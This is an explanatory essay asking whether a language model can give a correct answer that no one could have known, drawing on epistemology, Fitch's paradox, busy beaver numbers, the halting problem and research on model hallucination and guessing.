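# Can a Language Model Produce a Correct Answer That No One Could Have Known?

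## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer fragment by fragment, and the answer can be true even if no person ever knew it. Whether a model can produce a correct answer that nobody *could* have known is a harder question. It depends on what counts as a correct answer, and on who might have known what, and by which means. Philosophers study one part of the problem in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and computer scientists study the other in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

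### Three outputs

Suppose someone asks a model for 483,917 × 726,053 and the model correctly answers 351,349,389,601. There are about 405 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so the product of a pair picked at random has very probably never been written down. Most likely nobody knew this one, although anyone could have worked it out with a pencil in ten minutes.

Suppose someone asks a model whether Julius Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs on his head when he died, and it answers "even". Given a rule for what counts as a hair, the number was one or the other, so the answer has roughly a one-in-two chance of being correct. Presumably nobody counted the hairs. Someone attending to the body could have, but nobody alive today can, so whether anyone "could have known" depends on which people and which period we mean.

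The last output comes from research. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The conjecture had been open since 1939 (Gao 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). The map is a correct counterexample, and as far as the record shows, nobody had found it before. But any mathematician who happened to write it down in 1940 could have confirmed it by calculation.

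### How a language model writes an answer

In the strict sense, according to Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Its output is a probability for each token that might come next. On its own the function does nothing more. To make a chatbot, developers put it in a loop: the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats until the answer is complete. If *q* is the question and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the chance of that exact answer is

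P(*a*₁ … *a*ₙ | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

Small errors add up quickly under this rule. If each digit of the twelve-digit product is one token and has a 90% chance of being right when the digits before it are right, the whole product is right about 28% of the time. At 99% per digit, the figure is 89%.

A model can also write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. The steps become part of the sequence, so every later token depends on them. To multiply 483,917 by 726,053, a model might first write 483,917 × 726,000 = 351,323,742,000, then 483,917 × 53 = 25,647,601, and then add the two. Each step is easier to predict than the full product. If a model answers "yes" without such steps when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it is most likely relying on the many texts that state the theorem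 rather than working through the proof, as are most people who would answer "yes".

Only training, the prompt and the random draws can shape the answer, unless developers connect the model to tools, such as a program that runs code or fetches web pages. Training sets the function's internal numbers (its parameters), first to match a vast body of text and later to favour outputs that people or programs graded highly. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), by the consultant John D. Cook, describes an example of this limit from a couple of days after Alpöge's discovery. Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. The reply contradicted the premise and described the conjecture as an open problem. A model in the same family had just helped to find the counterexample, but the parameters of the model Cook used evidently did not reflect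 that work.

Training a model to match text is also different from training it to state truths. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper from September 2025, shows that the first stage of training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. A model could avoid errors by outputting only "I don't know" or by merely reproducing an error-free text, but neither model would be useful. Any model that goes beyond its training text will therefore produce some falsehoods that nobody wrote, but it can also produce truths that nobody wrote.

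### A true sentence and a known one

A sentence is true if things are as it describes them. Knowledge also requires a knower. For a long time, many philosophers held roughly that a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that these conditions are not enough. In its best-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His conclusion is true, he believes it and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones and the conclusion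 is true because of the coins in his own pocket.

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields true beliefs in a high share of cases. The share need not be 100%, but it must be well above one half, which excludes guesswork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the view mainly to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman.

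By that measure, the answer "even" for the number of Caesar's hairs fails, because that kind of process is right about half the time. A model that gets nearly all six-digit products right seems to do much better. But reliabilism is a theory about beliefs, and it is unclear whether a language model has any.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the simplest case against saying that a language model knows things. When asked which country lies south of Rwanda, a man called Bob and a chatbot both answer "Burundi". Bob can also look at a map, consult a book, ask someone or argue the point. The bare model only encodes that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of the question, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan compares this to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a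 fact that anyone could know.

Shanahan was concerned with when the word "belief" fits, and he thinks it fits better as developers add images, code, web access or a robot's body to the bare model. Many readers took him to mean that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so can never have beliefs, but he rejected that reading in his 2024 note.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They inferred a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 from some of a model's outputs on each case, then used it to predict the outputs they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about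 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do, at least on yes-or-no questions, but it does not show that the beliefs are true or well founded.

Whether a model *knows* anything then depends a good deal on the definition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on language models. One account requires a true belief that is consistent with everything else the model believes, and another requires a true belief plus some rationale for it. In their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions. On the loosest reading the paper discusses, a model knows whatever it outputs. That would make this report's question trivial, since a model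 would come to know each correct answer by printing it, and no such answer could remain unknown.

A model can produce a true output whether or not it knows anything. Arithmetic makes 351,349,389,601 the right product, whether a calculator prints it, a model prints it or someone deals it from a shuffled pack of digit cards. The model produces the number through a series of draws from probability distributions, and no step in that series requires a belief or a justification.

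### Producing, checking and proving

Producing an answer means writing down a candidate by any method, and checking an answer means deciding whether a given candidate is right. The technical literature calls these generation and verification. A proof is a finite argument from accepted premises that settles a statement, and each of its steps must be checkable.

The relative difficulty of finding an answer and checking it varies enormously. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), Cook imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the result. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Similarly, the Jacobian map took 87 years to find, but within about a day of its announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had verified it in Isabelle, a program that accepts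 a formal proof only if every step follows the rules (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Caesar's hairs turn this around. Producing an answer takes one word, and nobody now has any way to check it.

Checking examples of a claim may also fall short of proving it. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can confirm that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5, and can continue indefinitely without proving the claim. A model asked whether it is true can answer with just "yes" or "no", but if the correct answer is "yes", only a proof can establish it.

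Complexity theorists make part of this precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, extra information that makes the answer that quick to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given the names, a program need check only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports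 that most computer scientists believe the two differ, and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) puts Aaronson's confidence at 96%. If they were equal, Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a computer could in theory efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

### "Yes" and "no"

The case for "yes" is that a model can print a correct answer by chance. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could produce any finite string of text unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens. Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs, so a model that prints "odd" on one run and "even" on another has printed the correct answer once, though nobody knew it and nobody can now find out. On this view, an answer is correct if it matches the facts, however the model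 produced it.

People who answer "no" hold that an answer is correct only if something connects it to the fact, such as a calculation, a record or a proof. They argue that a person with enough time and the same materials could in principle follow whatever connection the model used, so somebody could have known the answer. Without that connection, the output is a guess that happened to match, which on this view is not a correct answer. Some reach the same conclusion from the training text. They argue that a model without tools can draw only on what people wrote, so whatever it gets right is something people already knew or could have worked out.

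## What it means that no one could have known

Whether anyone could have known an answer depends on who the possible knowers are, what evidence they have, which methods they can use and how much time they have. An answer is unknowable to a group under given conditions if nobody in the group could come to know it under those conditions. How many hairs Caesar had, for example, was knowable in 44 BC but is unknowable to today's historians. Two people with different groups or conditions in mind can therefore agree about everything a model has printed and still disagree about whether it has ever given an answer that nobody could have known.

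People specify the four things in very different ways. A pocket calculator satisfies the weakest version of "no one could have known", while under the strongest it is logically impossible for anyone to have known the answer.

### Answers that nobody had looked for

On the weakest reading, "no one could have known" means only that no one did know. The product of 483,917 and 726,053 is very probably an answer that no one knew. Language models can certainly produce correct answers of this kind, as can any calculator.

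A stricter interpretation limits the evidence to the available text. Suppose a woman in Leeds keeps a jar of coins and has never mentioned it to anyone. No one could learn from reading how many coins are in it. The product in the multiplication example may not appear in any text either, but it can be worked out from the rules of arithmetic, which do. A model that prints "212" for the coins could be right, but only by luck, so the answer is again yes. The number is unknowable only to people who are limited to reading, since the woman can count the coins.

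### Answers that would take too long

Sometimes everyone has the evidence and a method that is sure to work, but not enough time to carry it out. Suppose we want to know whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most 1,000 bits. A computer could check every string of up to that length to see whether it is a valid proof, but there are about 10³⁰¹ such strings. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check them all.

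A model can print "yes" or "no" in a second and may be right, so it can produce a correct answer here too. But that answer is out of reach only for people who search by trying every string. Someone with a good idea might find a short proof. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked whether a machine could do far better than such a search, and the modern form of his question is whether P equals NP.

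Aaronson also asks what it takes to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits that hardly anyone had read. Mathematicians would presumably call a prime of this form known even if all the computers on Earth could not store its digits, as long as they had a proof that it was prime. A prime seems to count as known if the expression for it picks out exactly one number and somebody has proved that number to be prime.

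A description can pick out exactly one prime without making that prime known. Otherwise, anyone could have broken the record for the largest known prime at once by announcing "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That number is prime by definition, it must exist because there is always a prime between *N* and 2*N*, and it is easy to write a program guaranteed to find it eventually. Yet nobody would have accepted it as a known prime.

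According to Aaronson, the two expressions differ in how quickly they lead to the digits. Given *k*, a known algorithm prints the digits of 2*ᵏ* − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Nobody had an algorithm for the next prime that was provably anywhere near as fast. A proof of Cramér's conjecture, which limits how far apart neighbouring primes can be, would supply one. The next prime would then become "known" in Aaronson's sense before anyone had printed any of its digits.

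A model asked for the first prime above 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 could reply "the smallest prime greater than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1", which is true but only repeats the question. Aaronson's test is a reasonable way to exclude such replies. It requires an answer to "which number?" to be in a form from which people can get the digits reasonably fast. A model can still avoid having to produce the whole number by answering a smaller question, such as what its last digit is. That digit has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a model that prints "7" may well be right.

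### Evidence that has gone and events that have not happened

More computing time would not help answer a question about Caesar's hairs, because none are left to count. A language model can still produce the correct answer, because it can print the right word.

Nobody can know next Saturday's lottery numbers today, but anyone can know them on Sunday, which reverses the timing of the Caesar case. A model might print the right numbers on Friday, so here the answer to the report's question is yes. Some philosophers would object that on Friday there is no fact yet for the numbers to match. On their view, the output becomes correct only after the draw. It is hard to say whether the lottery or Caesar is the stronger case of unknowability, since each answer is impossible to get at one time and easy to get at another.

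In *Unknowability*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher sorts unknowable truths by whether the logic of knowledge itself, the concepts involved or some fundamental principle prevents anyone from knowing them. The search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings falls under fundamental principles, because it would take more time, matter and energy than the universe can provide. The lottery arguably falls under concepts, since a draw whose result somebody already knew would not be fair. The coins in the jar and the product of the two numbers fit none of these categories, which seems right, because those answers are unknown but not unknowable. Caesar's hairs are harder to place. No principle prevented anyone from counting them in 44 BC, so they belong in the scheme only if it is physically impossible to reconstruct the number now.

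### Questions that standard set theory cannot settle

In mathematics, an answer may be out of reach because the accepted axioms, the assumptions from which proofs start, do not decide it. The usual axioms are those of ZFC, a version of set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly everything they do. ZFC cannot settle some concrete questions about busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

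They are about Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each containing a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of *n* states. Its state and the symbol on its current square determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Some combinations may make it halt instead.

The *n*th busy beaver number, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that halts when started on a tape of 0s. One two-state machine has states A and B. In state A, it writes 1 and switches to B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B, if it reads a 0, it writes 1, moves left and switches to A, and if it reads a 1, it halts. Started in state A, this machine halts on its sixth step. No two-state machine that halts takes more steps, so BB(2) is 6.

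There are only finitely many machines with *n* states. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) gives their number as (4*n* + 1)²ⁿ, which is 6,561 for two states and about 16.7 trillion for five. It is hard to tell which of them run forever. Anyone who watches a machine for long enough will see it halt if it ever does, but watching cannot show that it never will. Somebody has to find a proof of that.

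BB(3) is 21. In July 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, announced in *BB(5) = 47,176,870* that it had proved the fifth value after two years of work. The proof reduces the five-state machines to about 180 million cases. A contributor known as mxdys wrote it for the proof checker Coq, which checks it in about ten hours on an ordinary laptop. According to the July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR*, Marcelo Fornet used Claude that month to translate the proof for another checker, Lean, except for two especially difficult machines, whose proofs followed within two weeks.

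Nobody knows BB(6), and no model could print it in ordinary decimal notation even if somebody did, because it has more digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for August 2026 reports that fewer than 1,000 six-state machines remained undecided. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding BB(6) requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *m* with 3*m* + 1.

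BB(6) may just be very hard to determine. But for large enough *n*, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(*n*), provided that its axioms are sound. The argument uses a machine that checks every possible proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists and the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

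Suppose the machine has *n* states and ZFC could prove that BB(*n*) is some number *k*. Then ZFC could also prove that the machine never halts. The proof would show that the machine is still running after *k* steps, which by the definition of BB(*n*) means it will never halt. Since ZFC cannot prove that, it cannot prove the value of BB(*n*). The same is true for every larger *n*.

How large does *n* have to be? Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit figure, 7,910 states. By August 2025 other people had reduced it to 432. In October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Claude helped to write the formal proofs for the last three. (Leaving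 out the axiom of choice, the "C" in ZFC, makes no difference to any of these figures.)

The smallest *n* for which ZFC cannot settle BB(*n*) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this *n* was at most 20. In 2025, after new results gave a far larger lower bound for BB(6), he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether this *n* might be as small as 7.

Aaronson argues that there is a correct answer for a model to print even in such a case. It is a fact that BB(2) = 6 and BB(3) = 21, whatever axioms anyone prefers, so anyone who denies that there is a fact about BB(1000) must say at which *n* the facts stop. This is persuasive, because any given machine either halts after some number of steps or never does, and a finite list of halting times has a largest member. But some philosophers of mathematics hold that a mathematical statement is true only if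 there is a proof of it, and they would say that there is no correct answer where no proof is possible.

If one accepts Aaronson's view, a model can easily print a correct answer to a question that ZFC does not settle. Asked whether the 215-state machine ever halts, it need only print "no", which is right if ZFC is consistent. But someone could probably know that answer. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, observe that mathematicians generally agree that ZFC is consistent, even though ZFC cannot prove it. If mathematicians' grounds for this are good enough for knowledge, they know, without a proof from the standard axioms, that the machine never halts.

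The value of BB(215) is a better candidate, since there is no such consensus about it. Stronger axioms might settle it, but Aaronson shows that no systematic method can find the axioms that would settle every busy beaver number. If one could, a program could use those axioms to compute the numbers one after another, which no program can do. A model could not print BB(215) in decimal digits, but it could answer "odd" or "even", and one of those answers is right. ZFC may still be able to prove which, because a theory can fail to determine a number and still determine whether it is even. In 2020 Aaronson listed as open the related problem of whether any program can work out, for every *n*, if BB(*n*) is odd or even.

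### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Anyone who had the busy beaver number BB(*n*), or any larger number, could decide whether a given *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. If the machine was still running after that many steps, it would never stop. A program that could compute BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

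Some people think Turing's theorem limits what language models can get right. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that a model asked whether a program ever stops will sometimes answer with complete confidence. They argue that the answer comes from statistical inference, since no algorithm can decide the question for all programs, and that language models cannot, even in principle, give guarantees.

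The theorem rules out a single program that answers every case correctly, but a program can still be right about any one case. If one program always prints "it halts" and another always prints "it never halts", one of them is right about any given machine, even the 215-state machine that searches for a proof that 0 = 1. Aaronson mentions a 27-state machine that halts only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a model that prints "it never halts" about that machine is right, however it arrived at that answer.

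Turing's theorem also doesn't prevent correct answers to large batches of cases. For any fixed *n* there are finitely many *n*-state machines, so some finite table lists whether each one halts. The BB(5) proof amounts to such a table for five states. The theorem does rule out a single algorithm that produces the table for every *n*, but that limit applies to people with computers as much as to models.

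If a model could read programs of any length and always answered whether they halt, it would be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it made only finitely many mistakes, somebody could add a list of corrections and have the program that Turing proved impossible. Random sampling would not help, because another program could calculate the model's probabilities and always pick the likelier answer. The model may still be right about a particular machine.

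Garrido-Merchán and Puente's argument about guarantees is stronger, since a model's bare claim that a machine never halts guarantees nothing. But a model can also write a proof for a proof checker to confirm, which is how the busy beaver researchers use models. In August 2026, one contributor used Claude to prove the exact value of a number in a variant of the busy beaver game. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a clear rise in the number of settled six-state machines for September, due in large part to AI solvers.

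Dean and Naibo make a more careful argument from the same kind of theorem. No program can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether the accepted axioms prove it. They conclude that finding proofs is inherently difficult and that AI will not substantially change this. But they acknowledge that a problem may be hard in general and easier in the cases that interest people. For example, checking whether an arbitrary number is prime is relatively hard, but there is an old shortcut for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1. The statements that mathematicians choose to study might likewise be easier than average, or they might be harder. Alpöge's use of Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 is evidence that at least some famous open questions were easier than their age suggested. Dean and Naibo's argument is about how hard it is to find proofs in general, so it is no reason to think that a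 particular correct answer is beyond a model.

### Truths that nobody can know

There are also truths that nobody could know with any evidence, any method or any amount of time. Frederic Fitch published a short proof of this in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains that he got it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

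Let *p* be any statement, and let K*p* mean that somebody, at some time, knows that *p*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

1. Suppose somebody knows the following: *p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*. In symbols, K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
2. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them. So somebody knows that *p*, and somebody knows that nobody ever knows that *p*: K*p* ∧ K¬K*p*.
3. People can know only what is true. So, from the second half of line 2, nobody ever knows that *p*: ¬K*p*.
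4. The first half of line 2 and line 3 contradict each other: K*p* ∧ ¬K*p*.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false, and nobody knows that *p* and that nobody ever knows it: ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
6. Nothing in the argument depended on what *p* was or on how the world happens to be. So nobody could know this under any circumstances.

The statement "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" is true whenever *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows, but nobody could know the statement itself. So if there is even one truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know. Philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable are therefore committed to the awkward claim that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

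Now apply this to Caesar. Suppose that nobody ever knows whether the number of his hairs was odd or even, and consider two sentences:

- The number was even, and nobody will ever know that.
- The number was odd, and nobody will ever know that.

The number was one or the other, and we are supposing that the second half of each sentence is true, so exactly one of the sentences is true. Fitch's proof shows that nobody can know which one, because anyone who learned the first half of the true sentence would make its second half false.

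A model that prints both sentences has therefore printed a truth that is logically impossible to know. This takes no luck or intelligence, since a rubber stamp could print the same sentences. If the question is only whether a model can output an unknowable truth, the answer is yes, but that tells us almost nothing about models.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus about whether Fitch's proof goes wrong, or where. One of the main replies, by Neil Tennant, keeps the six lines but narrows the claim that every truth is knowable. Tennant calls a statement "Cartesian" if no contradiction follows from supposing that somebody knows it, and claims only that Cartesian truths are knowable. "The number was even" is Cartesian, but "The number was even, and nobody will ever know that" is not, so Fitch's proof does not count against the narrower claim.

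Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that Tennant has no reason for this restriction except that it avoids the paradox. Tennant answers that philosophers often clarify a principle by restricting it in this way, and that the narrower claim is more interesting to argue about. Everyone can agree that a statement may be unknowable because of its logical form, but people who believe in unknowable truths usually mean something more, such as facts about the world that no investigation could reveal.

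Timothy Williamson raises a more technical objection, that the paradox returns in sentences that seem to pass Tennant's test. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever finds out. Let *n* be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk. Take the sentence "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that, *n* is even". Since nobody ever knows about the pottery, the "if" clause is false, which makes the part after "and" true. The whole sentence is therefore true, and by Tennant's principle somebody could know it. But whoever knew it would know about the pottery, so *n* would have to be even. It is therefore possible for *n* to be even, and since *n* stands for one fixed number, it is even. The same reasoning with "odd" in place of "even" shows that *n* is odd. Tennant replies that one of the two sentences must fail the test. If *n* is 13, for example,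 and someone knew the first sentence, 13 would be even, which is a contradiction.

Tennant's restriction is useful here whether or not it saves the principle, because it separates the pair of Caesar sentences from the questions people presumably care about. Somebody could know without contradiction whether the number was even, what BB(215) is and which numbers will win on Saturday. If nobody can in fact know these things, the reason has to do with evidence, methods or time.

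### Does an unknowable correct answer undermine itself?

One argument seems to show that the idea is incoherent. Suppose somebody presents a model's output as a correct answer that was otherwise unknowable, meaning that nobody could have known it without the model. To present it as correct, they must have recognised that it is correct, and anyone who recognises this knows the answer. But whatever somebody knows, somebody could know. So the answer was knowable all along, and this example fails, as would any other.

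The argument works only if "knowable" means the same thing throughout, and usually it doesn't. Someone who reads the lottery results on Sunday can recognise that the numbers a model printed on Friday were correct, even though nobody could have known them on Friday. What people can know also depends on the method they use. Suppose a model finds a proof too long for anyone to write in a lifetime, and a proof checker confirms it. People can then know the theorem with the help of the model and the checker, though it may remain true that nobody could have known it unaided. Calling the theorem "otherwise unknowable" rules out knowing it by other methods, but not by this one. The contradiction disappears once we specify who is supposed to know, by when and by which method.

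If "no one could have known" covers every knower, every method and all of time, the argument proves that nobody can ever identify a particular output as correct when its truth is unknowable in that sense. But an answer can be correct without anyone recognising it, and we can sometimes know that at least one of several outputs is correct without knowing which. For example, if the parity in the Caesar sentences is lost for good, one of the two sentences is a correct output that nobody could ever know to be true.

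## When a true output counts as a correct answer

A model that prints both Caesar sentences has printed a true one, but few people would say it has answered the question. A correct answer seems to require more than a true sentence somewhere in the output. The model may also have to commit to one answer, do better than chance, use a process that is usually right, or give the right reasons. Stricter requirements exclude more outputs, and the strictest exclude some that almost anyone would call correct.

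### Lists that contain the answer

A monkey hitting ten digit keys at random, one per second, would need about 32,000 years on average to type 351,349,389,601, the product of 483,917 and 726,053. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is certain to print that number after about 351 billion steps. With unlimited time and memory, the program would print the answer to every question whose answer is a positive whole number. That includes the value of BB(215), even though ZFC cannot prove what it is.

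Printing the right string is not enough to answer a question correctly. A two-line counting program would eventually print the value of BB(215), but it would not indicate which number answers which question. To find that value in the output, someone would have to know it already or have some way to recognise it.

Information theory measures missing information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining options in half. Picking one of *N* options takes log₂ *N* bits, because that is how many halvings reduce *N* options to one. A list of all *N* options rules nothing out, so whoever selects from it supplies all of those bits.

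| Answer | Options | Chance of a blind guess | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| A birthday | 365 | 1 in 365 | 8.5 |
| A twelve-digit number | 900 billion | about 1 in 10¹² | 39.7 |

A hedge that lists every option, such as "The number of Caesar's hairs was odd or even", is true but provides no information. Other hedges provide part of an answer. If somebody asks for a birthday and the model replies "some time in autumn", the reply narrows 365 days to about 91, which provides 2 of the 8.5 bits needed to identify the day. So it makes sense to require the model to commit to one of the options the question asks about, though a vaguer reply can still be informative.

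Repeated attempts can amount to listing the possible answers. Researchers often measure a model by pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as *k* grows for any *p* above zero. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, the model got every problem right at least once. By then its attempts came close to a list of the options, and the correct one was identified with the answer key, not by the model.

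### Doing better than chance

A stopped clock gives a specific answer, and it is right for two minutes a day, or 1 minute in 720. A clock with its hands set at random would be right just as often. The stopped clock is useless even when it is right, because it would show the same time at any other moment.

A model can get a high score by giving the same answer every time. A program that prints "not prime" for every twelve-digit number is right about 96% of the time, because fewer than 4% of those numbers are prime, but it hasn't examined any of them. The fair baseline for a model's score is therefore the best fixed answer rather than a coin toss.

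A lucky guess is easier to rule out when a question has many possible answers. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, ChatGPT three years earlier would have had a one-in-ten chance of giving the correct seventh digit of 23/145, whereas current systems pass the calculation to a program that can do arithmetic. The survey also describes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, had to have a single exact number of at least about 20 digits as their answer. Anyone is unlikely to guess such a number, so the graders can accept the right one without checking a proof.

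### What a single match shows

How much a right answer should raise our confidence that the model worked it out depends on how easily a guess would have matched. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model can work out a certain kind of answer, in which case it will be right, and a 90% chance that it just guesses. If *g* is the chance that a guess is right, then by Bayes' rule

P(worked out | right) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *g*).

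For a parity, *g* is 1/2, and one right answer raises the probability that the model was not guessing from 10% to only 18%. Ten right answers in a row would raise it to 99%. For a twelve-digit number, *g* is about 10⁻¹², and one right answer leaves a chance of about 1 in 110 billion that the model was guessing.

People who guess usually know something about the answer. Rounding shows that 483,917 × 726,053 is close to 480,000 × 730,000, or about 350 billion, and the last digit must be 1 because 7 × 3 = 21. A guesser who gets within 1% and fixes the last digit still has about 700 million candidates. The chance that the right answer was a guess is then about 1 in 78 million, so the conclusion still holds.

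A match is weaker evidence against guessing if someone made a thousand attempts and shows us only the one that matched, since that makes *g* about a thousand times larger. Even when a match rules out guessing, it doesn't show that the model did the calculation, because the model may have found the answer or part of it somewhere. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

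All of this requires someone who already has the right answer to compare with the model's. Nobody can check whether Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs, so a model's answer to that question should not change anyone's opinion of the model.

### Birthdays and the reward for guessing

Some facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls them arbitrary facts, and its main example is birthdays. Nothing else about most people reveals their birthday, so a model that didn't learn the date in training can only guess. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

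The paper also proves a lower bound on such errors. It builds on an estimate due to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts the text has missed. If that share is *s*, each question has *E* possible wrong answers and there are *N* training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

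error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ.

The bound applies only to models with no training beyond that first stage, and it does not make errors inevitable, because a model can abstain. Individual guesses can also be right. If a model guesses 3,650 birthdays it has no information about, about ten of its answers should be correct.

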